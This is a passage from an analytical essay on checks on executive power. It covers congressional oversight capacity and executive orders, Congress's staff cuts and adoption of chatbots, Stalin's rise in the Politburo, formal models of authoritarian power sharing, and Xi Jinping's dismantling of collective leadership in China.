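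Few public hearings may therefore mean that Congress controls its agencies so well that they never disobey it, or equally that it has given up trying to control them. Epstein and O'Halloran acknowledge that the two look the same from outside, and Magill made a similar point about quiet periods between the branches.

Alarms fail when the people harmed do not know about the harm or cannot make legislators care. Most targets of the domestic spying that the Church Committee exposed in 1975 did not know that agencies were watching them. Most people who lost American foreign aid in 2025 live abroad and cannot vote. McCubbins himself says that members of Congress face no political consequences when scattered, unorganized groups fail to take part. The system therefore serves well-organized groups best.

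Congress can learn of a problem through complaints and still lack the votes to respond. McCubbins says that Congress loses control of an agency when the agency can act first, wants something different from Congress, and Congress has no effective way to reverse its decision. Reversing a decision usually takes a new law, so an agency that pleases either house, or the president, can often keep its policy.

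### The 1946 Act and the Budget Office

Early in the twentieth century Congress had very few staff to monitor federal agencies. The number of federal employees rose from about 50,000 in the 1870s to over 500,000 in the 1920s, while the committees of both houses together had little more than 300 staff in 1914. Committees often borrowed their experts from the agencies they were supposed to oversee.

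Congress set up what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 1921. President Wilson had vetoed an earlier version of the bill because it did not let the president remove the agency's head. In 1935 Congress made the government publish executive orders, the president's formal instructions to officials on how to carry out the law. Until then a president could issue thousands of directives without Congress promptly learning of them.

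The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946 went further by allowing each committee up to four professional staff members and enlarging the research service that answers members' questions, now the Congressional Research Service. The Act's drafters complained that Congress had long lacked "adequate facilities for the continuous inspection and review of administrative performance". Committee staff nearly doubled between 1946 and 1950.

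Congress still depended on the president's budget office for most estimates of policy costs. The Congressional Budget Office, created by the 1974 Act, began work in 1975 and gave Congress its own estimates. Its independence showed most clearly under unified government. In 1994, when Democrats held the presidency and both houses, the office judged that Bill Clinton's health plan would add to the deficit over its first several years, although the White House had promised savings. The estimate gave Republicans and doubtful Democrats a figure they could not easily have produced themselves, and the plan never came to a vote in either house.

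An analyst's career depends more on the quality of the estimate than on the president's success, so experts can have a motive to be accurate that legislators in the president's party lack. But Madison's rule about appointments still matters, because the president nominates the head of the GAO, who serves a 15-year term if the Senate consents. The last permanent head's term ended in December 2025, which gave Trump the right to nominate the next one.

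### Did better-informed Congresses restrain presidents?

Bolton and Thrower (2016), in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, used this history to test whether a hostile Congress restrains a president only when it has the means to do so. Most people expect presidents to issue more executive orders when the other party controls Congress, as a way around it, but several studies of the period since 1945 had found that they issue fewer. Bolton and Thrower argued that presidents issue more when an opposing Congress is poorly equipped and fewer when it is well equipped.

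In their theory, an ill-equipped Congress cannot write detailed laws even for a president it distrusts, so its laws leave him plenty of room. Since he dislikes what Congress intended, he gains a lot by using it. A well-equipped Congress writes tight laws for an opponent and loose ones for an ally, so an opposed president has less room and issues fewer orders. The theory assumes that presidents stay within the discretion the law gives them because they fear that courts will overturn their orders.

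Bolton and Thrower counted the executive orders issued each year from 1905 to 2013, excluding ceremonial ones such as flag designs. The yearly count averaged 140 and ranged from 20 to 501. They compared years of divided and unified government under the same president, and controlled for war, inflation, federal spending, changes of party in the White House, final years in office and a long-run trend. They split the data at 1945, when Congress's resources were starting to grow.

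Divided government was associated with 55 percent more executive orders from 1905 to 1944, but 10 percent fewer from 1945 to 2013. The difference between the two periods was statistically significant.

Many things changed around 1945, so they also measured capacity directly, by what the legislative branch spent and by the number of committee staff, and dropped the split. With either measure, the effect of divided government moved from positive to negative as Congress's resources grew. Their estimates for staff imply the following:

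| Committee staff | Executive orders under divided government, compared with unified |
|---|---|
| 300 | about 36 percent more |
| 1,100 | about the same |
| 3,000 | about 21 percent fewer |

The early result is less secure than its size suggests. Only six years before 1945 had divided government: 1911 and 1912, 1919 and 1920, and 1931 and 1932. These pairs fell at the end of the Taft, Wilson and Hoover presidencies, and that timing could itself explain the extra orders. Controlling for a president's final year only partly addresses this problem. But Bolton and Thrower also replaced divided government with two measures that vary much more, the ideological distance between president and Congress and the share of seats held by the president's party. With either measure, presidents issued more orders when Congress was more opposed to them.

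The later result is more fragile. It stays negative when the split moves by a year or two, but it is not statistically significant with a split at 1946 and narrowly misses significance with one at 1947. Staff numbers alone cannot explain a reversal in the mid-1940s, because committees did not have 1,100 staff until the 1960s. The new publication rules of 1935 and 1946 may partly explain it.

Bolton and Thrower found that the president's own resources did not explain the pattern. The size of the majority party in Congress made no significant difference either, which is surprising because a large majority should find it easier to overturn an order. Barber, Bolton and Thrower (2019) reached a different result for governors in *Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems*. They argued that governors act more freely when the parties are polarized and the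 majority is thin, because the legislature then struggles to retaliate. They analyzed more than 24,000 orders, according to Vanderbilt University's *When legislatures can and can't check executive powers* (2019). A legislature may need both expertise and votes, which are separate kinds of strength.

The early period reveals more about the two conditions because Congress had a motive to resist presidents but little means to do so. Its opposition seems to have led presidents to act alone more often. Conflicting interests may therefore be worse than no conflict when the capacity to resist is missing.

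Trump's many orders in 2025 fit the prediction that a president issues more orders when a well-equipped Congress is on his side. The proposed mechanism fits less well, because he relied largely on old laws rather than looser new ones, and fear of the courts did not restrain him much. In The New Republic's *Does Congress Even Want Power Anymore?*, Matt Glassman, a Congress specialist at Georgetown University, offers a simpler explanation: members often like what the president is doing and don't want to take the power away while he is using it. Congress's own auditors told it that the pocket rescission was illegal, so it was not held back by a lack of information.

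### Staff cuts and chatbots

A majority that does not want to be well informed can also dismiss its experts. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on scientific questions. A 1984 paper from the office concluded that a near-perfect defense against Soviet missiles was too remote a prospect to guide policy, while Ronald Reagan was promoting the idea. Republicans won both houses in 1994 after promising a smaller Congress. In 1995 they closed the office, saving about $22 million a year, and cut House committee staff by about a third.

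Bolton and Thrower still found fewer executive orders under divided government when they looked at 1995 to 2013 separately, so the cuts did not bring back the pattern of Taft's day. But the number of executive orders is a poor measure of the effect of losing technical advice, which would show up in the quality of laws on subjects such as computing.

Congress never fully reversed the cuts. Its committees now have about 2,000 to 2,500 staff, down from a peak of more than 3,000. The GAO has about 3,500 employees, down from about 5,000 in the early 1990s. The Congressional Research Service has about 600 and the Congressional Budget Office fewer than 300. The executive branch has about two million civilian employees. In June 2025, while the GAO was investigating Trump's impoundments, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting the GAO's budget by almost half, but Congress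 did not enact the cut.

Chatbots are a cheaper way to add capacity than hiring people. The House banned Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 but reversed the ban in September 2025, as Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reported. It planned to provide up to 6,000 licenses for a year. In March 2026 the Senate approved Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT for work with Senate data, according to a memo in 404 Media's *Here's the memo approving Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot for use*. House staff may also use Anthropic's Claude. Among Congress's support agencies, the Congressional Research Service has tested models that draft bill summaries, and the GAO has tried one that searches its past reports.

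The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by August 2026 congressional staff were using chatbots, with little oversight, to write speeches, sort mail, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. The last two uses matter most for checking the president. In Bolton and Thrower's theory, Congress restrains a president by writing detailed laws. A small staff can write and check far more detail with a capable model.

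Congress has been slow to build its capacity to use AI. Wilson (2026), who trains congressional staff, told a House subcommittee that these staff feel behind and are unsure what the rules permit. The House's AI center had no dedicated staff or money, and its security reviews took too long for tools that change every few months.

The tools also help with only part of the information gap. A model can compare an agency's budget request with ten years of earlier ones overnight, which will expose some padding, but it cannot read invoices that the agency has not handed over. In Niskanen's example, the agency's whole advantage came from a cost that nobody else could see. Secrecy is greatest in intelligence work, where even the rules for using chatbots are unclear. The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* reports that a spokesperson for the Democrats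 on the Senate Intelligence Committee declined to discuss the committee's policy, and that one for the Republicans did not immediately respond.

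## Stalin and the Politburo, 1922 to 1937

If a dictator breaks his word to his colleagues, nobody outside their circle will make him keep it, so all they can do is remove him. They cannot issue a subpoena, go to court or wait for the next election, which are all open to a congressional committee that cannot see what an agency is doing.

In 1922 Joseph Stalin was one of seven members of the Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Communist Party and through it the country. His colleagues had the votes to dismiss him, and several of them were more famous than he was. By 1937 he could have almost any Politburo colleague arrested, although the party's rules had hardly changed.

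### The only check on a dictator

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik starts from the premises that no independent authority can enforce agreements between a dictator and his allies, and that they can always use violence to settle disputes. Few dictators control enough soldiers, officials and money to govern alone, so they share power with a ruling coalition, the allies whose support keeps them in office. A dictator would like to take more power at his allies' expense, and only their threat to replace him deters him.

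The threat is real. Svolik collected data on dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death, election, hereditary succession or the vote of a ruling body. He could establish what happened to 303 of them.

| How the dictator lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
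| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The 68 percent covers only leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means. According to McGovern (2016), in *Dictators Who Dominate*, these were about two-thirds of the leaders in Svolik's data, so insiders removed a little under half of the total. Some cases are hard to classify. Svolik counts Nikita Khrushchev's fall in 1964 as a removal by insiders, although it formally ended in a vote of the party's Central Committee.

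Svolik calls a dictatorship a contested autocracy if the leader's allies can still credibly threaten to remove the leader, and an established autocracy if they no longer can. He cites Stalin as an example of a leader who began as first among equals and moved from contested to established autocracy.

### The General Secretary

In April 1922 the Central Committee gave Stalin the new post of General Secretary. Vladimir Lenin, who had led the revolution, approved. Stalin's best-known colleagues seemed to have better jobs. Leon Trotsky headed the army, Grigory Zinoviev ran the party in Petrograd (later Leningrad), and Lev Kamenev ran Moscow.

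The General Secretary's office kept files on party officials and placed thousands of them a year in jobs around the country, including many of the secretaries who ran the party in each region. These secretaries had a large say in choosing delegates to the party congress. The congress elected the Central Committee, which chose the Politburo and the General Secretary.

Stalin was helping to choose the people who would decide whether he kept his job, an arrangement historians call the "circular flow of power". The party had nothing like Madison's rule about appointments. Regional secretaries backed Stalin partly out of gratitude, but also because many had local critics and rivals and wanted a leader in Moscow who would leave them in place.

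In December 1922, half paralyzed by strokes, Lenin dictated a letter warning that Stalin had gathered enormous power and might not use it carefully. In January he added that his comrades should find a way to move Stalin to another post.

Zinoviev worried too. In the summer of 1923 he and several others discussed how to rein in the Secretariat, and the Central Committee then gave Zinoviev, Trotsky and Bukharin places on the Orgburo, the committee that supervised appointments. This gave them the right to see what Stalin was doing, but they hardly ever attended. The work was dull, and they preferred writing theory and giving speeches to spending evenings on the posting of provincial officials.

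The clearest chance to remove Stalin came in May 1924. Lenin had died in January, and his widow gave Lenin's letter to the Central Committee shortly before a party congress. Stalin offered to resign. Zinoviev and Kamenev spoke in favor of keeping him, and Trotsky said nothing.

A vote would have been enough to stop Stalin, and it carried little risk because nobody yet expected to go to prison for losing an argument in the Central Committee. But Zinoviev and Kamenev thought the danger came from Trotsky, a war hero with an army behind him, and they needed Stalin's delegates to oppose him. In the inequality from the first section, *p* was high and *c* was low, but they thought *B*, the gain from stopping Stalin, was close to zero or negative.

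### Three alliances

Trotsky attacked the party leadership in October 1923 for appointing local secretaries from above. Stalin, Zinoviev and Kamenev controlled the party press and most of the delegates, and a party conference condemned Trotsky in January 1924. They also replaced his deputy and the army's chief political officer. A year later Trotsky gave up the war commissariat.

Trotsky wrote in 1935, from exile, that he could have staged a military coup without bloodshed, but that it would only have hastened the dictatorship by officials that he was fighting. He may have overrated his chances, since his rivals had already begun replacing the men around him. The party had also banned organized factions in 1921, with Trotsky's support, so anyone who gathered colleagues to plan Stalin's removal was already breaking party rules.

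Zinoviev and Kamenev wanted to expel Trotsky from the party, but Stalin refused. In 1925, with Trotsky beaten, they fell out with Stalin over economic policy and his growing power. At the party congress that December, Kamenev told the delegates that Stalin could not unite the party's leadership. But the Moscow delegation no longer followed Kamenev, because the new Moscow secretary, Nikolai Uglanov, had sided with Stalin. Only Zinoviev's Leningrad delegation voted with them, and they lost by 559 votes to 65. Trotsky, who had little reason to help the men who had demanded his expulsion, did not speak. Within weeks Stalin's ally Sergei Kirov took over the party in Leningrad.

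Trotsky, Zinoviev and Kamenev joined forces in 1926, two years after their combined votes might have been enough to stop Stalin. By then they controlled no region, newspaper or army. The Central Committee removed Zinoviev and Trotsky from the Politburo that year, and the party expelled both in November 1927.

Stalin's main ally in this fight was Nikolai Bukharin, who edited the party newspaper, *Pravda*. Bukharin favored letting peasants farm and trade for themselves. In early 1928, with the cities short of grain, Stalin began seizing it by force, and Bukharin turned against him. Two other Politburo members sided with Bukharin: Alexei Rykov, who headed the government, and Mikhail Tomsky, who ran the trade unions. The Politburo had nine members, so they needed two more votes.

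In July 1928 Bukharin secretly visited Kamenev. According to Kamenev's notes, Bukharin compared Stalin to Genghis Khan and complained that Stalin changed his theories depending on which rival he wanted to get rid of. Bukharin had counted on two more Politburo members, Mikhail Kalinin and Kliment Voroshilov, but they had backed out.

Bukharin could still have appealed openly to the party, where many people disliked the grain seizures. But he feared splitting it in a crisis, and he would have faced the same charge of factionalism he had recently made against Trotsky and Zinoviev. So he kept voting for compromise resolutions. In January 1929 Trotsky's supporters published Kamenev's notes, and Stalin used them as proof that Bukharin was plotting. Bukharin left the Politburo in November 1929, and Tomsky and Rykov followed in 1930. Uglanov, who had moved to Bukharin's side, had already lost control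 of the Moscow party organization.

Stalin's rivals could see each of these moves. They voted on most of them, and usually some of them had asked for the move. Their mistake was about what would come next, a problem that another group of models addresses directly. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) explains one of these models, which comes from *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006). In this model, each member of a ruling group has a certain amount of power, and any subgroup that outweighs the rest can eliminate them and divide their share. But the winners cannot make a binding promise not to turn on one another afterwards.

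A group of two never lasts, because the stronger member removes the weaker. A group of three with powers of 3, 4 and 5 is stable, because no member outweighs the other two combined, and if two of them removed the third, the stronger of the pair would then remove the other. If there is also a fourth member with a power of 10, the other three will remove him, because their combined power is 12.

Suppose a fifth member joins with a power of 20, whom Gehlbach and his co-authors compare to Stalin. The other four have a combined power of 22 and could remove him, but the member with 10 will refuse because he himself would be removed next. So all five stay, but they are safe only if nobody leaves. If even the weakest member goes, the strongest faces three members with a combined power of only 19 and can eliminate them all.

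In the model, everyone looks ahead and sees this. In 1925 Zinoviev and Kamenev either did not see it or thought they would be the ones to gain. Stalin told the December congress that he had opposed expelling Trotsky because a party that cuts off one member today will cut off another tomorrow and a third the day after.

### How small gains add up

Svolik's own model, which he set out in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) and developed in the book, is about a dictator whose allies cannot fully see what he does. The dictator gets chances to take power from his allies. They notice signs that he may be doing so, but they let small gains pass because they cannot be certain and a failed coup would do them great harm. Each gain makes a later coup less likely to succeed.

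An invented example shows how this can end. Let *p* be the chance that a coup succeeds and *q* how sure the allies are that the dictator has broken the bargain. Removing a dictator who really has broken it is worth 20 to them. Removing one who has not is worth nothing, and a failed coup costs them 10. They act when

*p* × *q* × 20 > (1 − *p*) × 10

Suppose each gain he gets away with lowers the chance of a successful coup by five percentage points. The allies also become more suspicious each time.

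| Gains so far unpunished | Chance that a coup succeeds | How sure the allies must be to act | How sure they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 1 | 45% | 61% | 55% |
| 2 | 40% | 75% | 70% |
| 3 | 35% | 93% | 90% |
| 4 | 30% | Not worth it even if certain | 100% |

Each gain makes the allies surer, but it also raises the certainty they need before attempting a coup, so they keep falling a little short. By the time they are certain, a coup has an expected gain of 6 and an expected loss of 7. They can no longer credibly threaten one, and the autocracy is established.

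This result depends on the dictator taking small steps. If he had tried to take all four gains at once, in the open, his allies would have been certain of his intentions while a coup still had an even chance, and they would have acted, since 10 is more than 5. He also needs luck. If each of the four steps carries a one-in-four chance that the evidence against him is strong enough for his allies to act, he gets through all four less than a third of the time. Svolik reaches the same general conclusion, that personal rule should be rare but should appear in dictatorships of every kind.

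Other research also suggests that most dictators don't get that far. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes work arguing that many dictatorships are a lasting balance between factions that cannot defeat one another. *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo, 2023) presents a model in which the opposition gets only occasional opportunities to fight, and the ruler can increase his power only up to a limit that depends on circumstances. May 1924 looks like such an opportunity, and Stalin's colleagues never got another as good.

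Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, show more exactly why a stronger ruler is harder to remove. Let *κ* be the share of all political power that a leader needs behind him to govern, and *λ* the share that the ruler holds personally. He recruits just enough allies to make up the difference. The share of those allies who must desert him for a rebellion to succeed is

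(2*κ* − 1) / (*κ* − *λ*)

Suppose governing takes 60 percent of political power, and the ruling coalition holds exactly that much. A challenger who wins over everyone outside the coalition has 40 percent and still needs 20 points from the ruler's allies. If the ruler personally holds 10 percent, his allies hold 50, and two-fifths of them must desert him. If he holds 30 percent, his allies hold 30, and two-thirds of them must desert. If he holds 40 percent, all of them must. If he holds more than 40 percent, nobody can assemble 60 percent without him.

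An ally also has to guess what the others will do, because he cannot safely ask them. In Boix and Svolik's model, he joins a rebellion only if the challenger's offer exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the share of allies who must desert for the rebellion to succeed, multiplied by the sum of what he now gets from the ruler and the punishment for a failed rebellion. If his current benefits and the punishment are each 5 and the necessary share is 40 percent, the challenger must offer more than 4. If the share rises to 80 percent and the punishment to 15, the challenger must offer more than 16. A ruler can therefore protect himself with jobs or with fear. Stalin relied mostly on jobs in the 1920s and added far more fear in the 1930s.

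If dictators who survive have often become stronger, the risk of a coup should fall the longer they stay in power. Svolik's data, as McGovern reports them, are consistent with this. The median dictator lasted 3.5 years and the average one 7.2, and about 10 percent lasted at least 20 years. If the risk of losing office were the same every year, a median of 3.5 years would mean that only about 2 percent lasted that long.

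The comparison is only indirect evidence. The figures include every way of leaving office, including death, not just coups. Many leaders fell within months, and excluding those who lasted less than a year raises the median to six years, so the risk falls less steeply after the first year. Some dictators may also have been strong from the start, and they would last longer than the others even if they never took anything from their allies.

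How long-serving dictators lose power fits the model better. A foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, an uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died after a stroke, so none of them was removed by his inner circle.

### The terror

From the end of 1930, every full member of the Politburo supported Stalin. They could still have stopped him if enough of them had wanted to, and a few protected their own people. Sergo Ordzhonikidze, who ran heavy industry, shielded factory managers and engineers from the police for years.

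Some old party members later said that several delegates to the congress of early 1934 asked Kirov to replace Stalin. In their account, Kirov refused and told Stalin, and many delegates crossed out Stalin's name in the secret ballot for the Central Committee. The official count recorded three votes against him, and historians have not settled what happened. If the story is true, the delegates were trying to do what Lenin had suggested 11 years earlier, but they now needed a challenger willing to risk his life.

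A gunman killed Kirov that December. Historians still argue over whether Stalin was involved, but he used the murder to bring charges of terrorism against his old rivals. In August 1936 a Moscow court sentenced Zinoviev and Kamenev to death after a public trial. Tomsky killed himself the same month. In September Stalin, on holiday on the Black Sea, telegraphed that Nikolai Yezhov should take over the security police, and the Politburo agreed.

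Ordzhonikidze argued with Stalin over the arrest of his own deputy and died in February 1937, by most accounts by suicide. Days later the Central Committee voted to hand Bukharin and Rykov over to Yezhov. In June the police shot Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and seven other senior commanders, the people best placed to lead a coup. That same month Grigory Kaminsky, the health commissar, criticized the police at a Central Committee meeting. The police arrested him that day and later shot him.

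Khrushchev told the party in 1956 that the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 people whom the 1934 congress elected as full or candidate members of the Central Committee. Their interests conflicted sharply with Stalin's, and together they still had the legal right to dismiss him. But the police reported to Stalin and listened to their conversations, and he had just had the army's leaders killed. Anyone who sounded out a colleague risked being reported. Kaminsky tried to resist alone, and others saw him punished for it.

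The men closest to Stalin faced a smaller danger than the Central Committee as a whole. In early 1934 he had 14 colleagues in the Politburo, counting candidate members, and by 1940 the police had shot four of them. Vyacheslav Molotov, Lazar Kaganovich and Voroshilov survived and signed lists of people to be executed. They had regular access to Stalin, and so the best chance of acting against him, but they could reasonably hope that obedience would keep them alive. Some of them also believed in what they were doing, and Molotov defended the terror for the rest of his life. The few members who might have been able to act therefore had interests much closer to Stalin's than the Central Committee as a whole did.

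McGovern argues that purges of this kind break up the networks of trust that a coup needs and replace people who had their own followers with people who depend on the leader. She expects a purge to raise the risk of a coup at first, because it angers the leader's allies while some of them can still strike. Stalin acted in the order that her argument implies is safer. He took his rivals' jobs in the 1920s, when he lacked the power to kill them, and did not kill them until they had been out of office for years.

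We can learn very little from the formal rules about whether Stalin and his colleagues had similar power. The same committees had the same right to dismiss him in 1924 and in 1937, but their membership, control of the police, and members' ability to talk to each other in private had changed. His colleagues did not see the need to stop him until they no longer could. The Soviet case is therefore a poor example of Svolik's mechanism if "imperfect information" means hidden acts, since Stalin's main steps were public, but a much better one if it means hidden intentions.

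### When the balance returned

Boix and Svolik argue that the distribution of power explains this better than Stalin's personality does, citing periods when his power changed for reasons outside his control. During the Second World War he had to give his associates more freedom to run their departments. As soon as the war ended, he attacked several of them personally to regain his former position.

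Stalin's health then failed, and he spent long periods away from Moscow. The rest of the ruling group kept meeting without him, 39 times in 1950, 38 in 1951 and 42 in 1952. When Stalin ran the meetings, he chose who came, when they met and what they discussed, often late at night and with no minutes. Without him, the same men had a fixed membership, agendas and a division of work. These are only two episodes, and in the second the members may have been preparing for his death. But the men and the system were the same, so the change is hard to explain by anything but his absence. Regular meetings and rules help allies keep track of their leader, but on Boix and Svolik's account they last only while the allies can still remove him.

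Stalin died in March 1953, and the rivals who succeeded him were much closer to equal in power. In June the others had Lavrenty Beria, the security chief and the most feared of them, arrested at a meeting with the help of army officers. Gehlbach and colleagues match this case to the group with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, where the three weaker members remove the strongest.

In 1957 a majority of the leadership tried to unseat Khrushchev, partly because they suspected that he was attacking Stalin's record to prepare for removing several of them. He appealed to the Central Committee, which backed him. The losers were not executed, and Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia. A failed challenge had become much less dangerous than under Stalin, and in 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues tried again and succeeded.

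## China from collective leadership to Xi Jinping

Khrushchev's colleagues could vote him out, but the Soviet party never settled when a leader had to leave if his colleagues didn't remove him. China's Communist Party came closer. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, his successors introduced fixed terms, retirement ages and regular meetings, and in 2002 Jiang Zemin handed the party leadership to Hu Jintao. According to *China in Xi's "New Era"* (Shirk, 2018), Jiang was the first ruler of a communist country to leave office without dying or being removed in a coup.

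Svolik's 2012 book used China as an example of regular succession. *Balances, Norms and Institutions* (Fewsmith, 2021) quotes its passage predicting that Xi Jinping, then the heir apparent, would serve "no more than two five-year terms" and answer to party bodies that balanced two coalitions. Shirk reads Svolik as less confident, because Svolik also questioned whether the arrangement would bind Xi as it had bound earlier leaders. Xi is now in his third term, and ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that observers widely expect him to secure a fourth in 2027.

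### The arrangement after Mao

Tens of millions starved in Mao's Great Leap Forward, and his Cultural Revolution destroyed the careers of thousands of officials. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, led the country from the late 1970s. He blamed these disasters more on a system that concentrated power in one man than on Mao himself.

The state constitution of 1982 limited presidents to two consecutive five-year terms, but the presidency is largely ceremonial. A Chinese leader's power comes from two other jobs, general secretary of the party and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. No document limited how long anyone could hold either job. Hu Jintao's advisers hoped he would write a two-term limit for the general secretary into the party's constitution, but he never did.

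Top leaders retired by custom, and the custom began as a way to remove a rival. In 1997 Jiang forced out Qiao Shi by making 70 the retirement age for the Politburo, then exempted himself although he was 71. In 2002 the leadership lowered the age to 68 to force out another popular member.

The Politburo's Standing Committee, the seven to nine people at the top of the party, balanced several factions. Under Hu Jintao, each member ran his own policy area and the general secretary was only first among equals. Fewsmith finds similar balances in the 1980s, when Premier Zhao Ziyang could not choose the head of the State Planning Commission, a limit that reflected the standing of Chen Yun, a conservative veteran who had joined the Politburo 14 years before Deng.

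Retired leaders, known as elders, also restrained the top leader. Deng chose Hu as Jiang's successor years in advance, and Qiao Shi told senior party members about this choice when he stepped down, which made it hard for Jiang to promote his own aide instead. Jiang then constrained Hu in a similar way. As he left, he expanded the Standing Committee from seven members to nine and put two protégés on it. He also kept the chairmanship of the military commission until 2004 and promoted its two vice chairmen, Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong, and Hu never managed to appoint vice chairmen of his own.

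The formal check on all of them was the Central Committee, whose roughly 200 full members elect the general secretary. But its members owe their jobs to the top leaders, much as Stalin's regional secretaries did. Shirk compares them with the Catholic cardinals, who elect a pope and keep their votes until they turn 80, whatever he thinks of them. The Central Committee met only seven times in the five years before she wrote.

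The members of the Standing Committee were nearly equal and had the power to restrain one another, but they did little checking because each gained more from being left alone. Hu and his colleagues avoided questioning one another for fear of an open split, and each pushed for a bigger budget for the bureaucracies he looked after. Corruption spread through the party and the army. Bo Xilai, a Politburo member who ran the city of Chongqing, campaigned openly for promotion, and nobody stopped him until his police chief fled to a US consulate in February 2012 with evidence about a murder.

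### How Xi dismantled it

Xi took over the party in November 2012 and began a campaign against corruption. By late 2017, Shirk reports, the party's discipline commission had punished almost 1.4 million members, including more than a hundred generals and admirals. Xi accused six powerful politicians and officers of plotting to seize power, including Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong, whom Jiang had chosen for the military commission. By 2018 Jiang was 91, and Hu kept out of Xi's way, so the elders no longer had much influence.

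The 2017 party congress still followed some of the customs. Xi let a close ally, Wang Qishan, retire at the usual age, and the new Standing Committee included people linked to Jiang and Hu. But Xi did not name a successor to train for the job. He also dropped the straw polls that the Central Committee had held in 2007 and 2012 before choosing leaders, and instead interviewed 57 senior officials himself.

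In March 2018 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, abolished the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to 2, with three abstentions. The presidency was the least powerful of Xi's three posts, but the only one with a written term limit. In October 2022 he took a third term as party general secretary at 69, while two Standing Committee members aged 67 left. His allies filled the committee's other six seats.

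The purges then reached people Xi had promoted himself. The military commission that he chose in 2022 had seven members.

| Member in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, chairman | Still in office |
| Zhang Youxia, vice chairman | Party expelled him in September 2026 |
| He Weidong, vice chairman | Party expelled him in October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Party expelled him in June 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Party expelled him in September 2026 |
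| Miao Hua | Party expelled him in October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Now vice chairman, and in the Politburo since October 2026 |

Investigators had opened the cases against Zhang Youxia and Liu by January 2026, according to CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026). The leadership accused both men of disloyalty and corruption. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) describes Zhang as a close ally of Xi.

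Attendance at the Central Committee gives a rough idea of how large the losses are. In 2022 the party congress elected 205 full members and 171 alternates. According to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), 162 full members and 117 alternates attended the meeting in October 2026, so about a quarter of the original 376 were missing. Deaths and illness alone are unlikely to account for so many absences in four years.

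### Councils need a threat behind them

The Chinese Communist Party still holds a congress every five years, and its Politburo and Central Committee still meet. Boix and Svolik offer an explanation of why such bodies can keep meeting when they no longer restrain anyone.

In their model, the ruler knows how much money and patronage there is to share each year and his allies do not. When he says there is none, he may be telling the truth or keeping it for himself. Allies who cannot check have to consider rebelling in every bad year, and sometimes they bring down an honest ruler. If they go through the accounts with him at regular meetings, they can reserve the threat of rebellion for when he cheats. The ruler benefits too, because he no longer risks his position each time the economy does badly, and a safer position gives him more to lose by cheating.

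How well this works depends on the chance that a rebellion would succeed. Let *F* be that chance, *g* the chance that a year is good enough for there to be anything to share, and *s* the share of the benefits that he has promised his allies. The ruler keeps his promise only if he is patient enough, which here means that he values next year's benefits at no less than a certain fraction of this year's. The fraction is

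*s* / (*s* + *F*(*g* − *s*)) without a council

*s* / (*s* + *gF*(1 − *s*)) with one

Suppose that six years in ten are good, the allies' share is 40 percent, and the ruler values next year's benefits at 85 percent of this year's.

| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Patience needed without a council | Patience needed with one | What a ruler at 0.85 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.69 | Shares either way |
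| 25% | 0.89 | 0.82 | Shares only if there is a council |
| 5% | 0.98 | 0.96 | Cheats either way |

So a council can make up for a moderately weak threat, but it cannot replace the threat. *F* falls as a ruler's personal power grows, as it did under Stalin, even if the council still meets and its members clearly see that he is cheating them.

Mexico is Boix and Svolik's best example of a council that worked. It had over 50 presidents in the first four decades after independence. From 1929 a single ruling party brought the country's strongmen together, and power then changed hands peacefully every six years. Their statistical evidence is less direct, because nobody can measure the balance of power inside a dictatorship. They used stand-ins such as how far a country's exports depend on a few products, and found that legislatures appeared and disappeared roughly as their model predicts.

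In China, Xi worked on *F*. The armed police, who put down unrest, used to answer jointly to the military commission and the cabinet, but now answer only to the commission, which he chairs. He also leads the National Security Commission and handles internal security directly, which Shirk thinks lowers the risk of a coup. Compulsory loyalty pledges make it harder for colleagues to organize against him, because they hear one another promise to support him.

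Fewsmith thinks the rules never had much force. China has no court or legislature that could enforce them against the party's leader, so leaders kept the rules that suited them and ignored the others. Deng could have created an outside enforcer, but he had ruled out any "Western-style separation of powers".

### Why a leader may refuse to share power

*Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) argues that a leader who gives his allies jobs and money shares power with them only if the deal also ensures that breaking it would hurt him. Saudi Arabia gives its citizens well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics, but the jobs give them no way to resist if the king changes his mind. Strong institutions can make breaking a deal harmful to the leader. Where institutions are weak, his promise to obey them is as unreliable as any other, so he can share power only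 by letting allies keep some force of their own, such as a ministry with troops.

That force can also overthrow the leader. In Chad, a 1979 agreement divided the top jobs among three warring parties, and the defence minister used his troops to seize power in 1982. Across Africa, ethnic groups with posts in the central government attempt and carry out coups more often than groups without them.

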